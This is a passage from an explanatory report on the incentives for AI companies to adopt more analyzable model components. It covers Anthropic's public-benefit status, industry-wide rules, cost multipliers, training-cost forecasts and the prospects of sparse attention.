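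Anthropic has some legal freedom to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to prepare for selling shares to the public, says the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This allows the company to pay for a more analyzable model but doesn't require it to.

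Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads it as saying that Anthropic wouldn't slow its development of more capable models on its own and believes most such measures have to apply to the whole industry. That position is about the pace of development, but the same competitive pressure affects which components companies choose.

### Rules and agreements

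A rule or an agreement between companies could make a small loss of efficiency easier to accept. A company that adopts a component with a multiplier of 1.15 alone falls about a month behind its competitors. If they all adopt it, they still have to pay for more compute, but none falls behind the others. A rule or agreement wouldn't work nearly as well with a multiplier of 10, because any company outside it would gain a lead of about 17 months.

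Deciding what to require would also be hard. A rule that named a particular component could commit the industry to a bad design. SoLU, for example, looked promising before researchers found its flaws. A rule based on an interpretability score would encourage companies to raise the score by moving complexity into parts of the model that it doesn't measure.

A better rule might require companies to show what their understanding of a model lets them do, such as predict its failures on tests that outsiders design. Companies could then choose between replacing components and using post-hoc tools, and an analyzable component would have commercial value if it lowered the cost of meeting the requirement.

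### Forecasts

In 2024, Epoch AI predicted that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate. At that price, a multiplier of 1.15 would add at least $150 million. The higher cost doesn't necessarily make adoption less likely, because the companies' revenues are growing too, and a serious failure in a more capable model could cost far more than $150 million.

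Sparse attention seems the most likely of these replacements to reach widely used models, because companies already want to process long texts more cheaply. Components that only help analysts will probably stay in research models unless a rule changes the incentives or post-hoc tools miss something serious that a replacement would have revealed. Even without a new rule, companies would be more likely to adopt replacements if they could convert large models cheaply and reliably, because they could try a replacement without risking their main training run.
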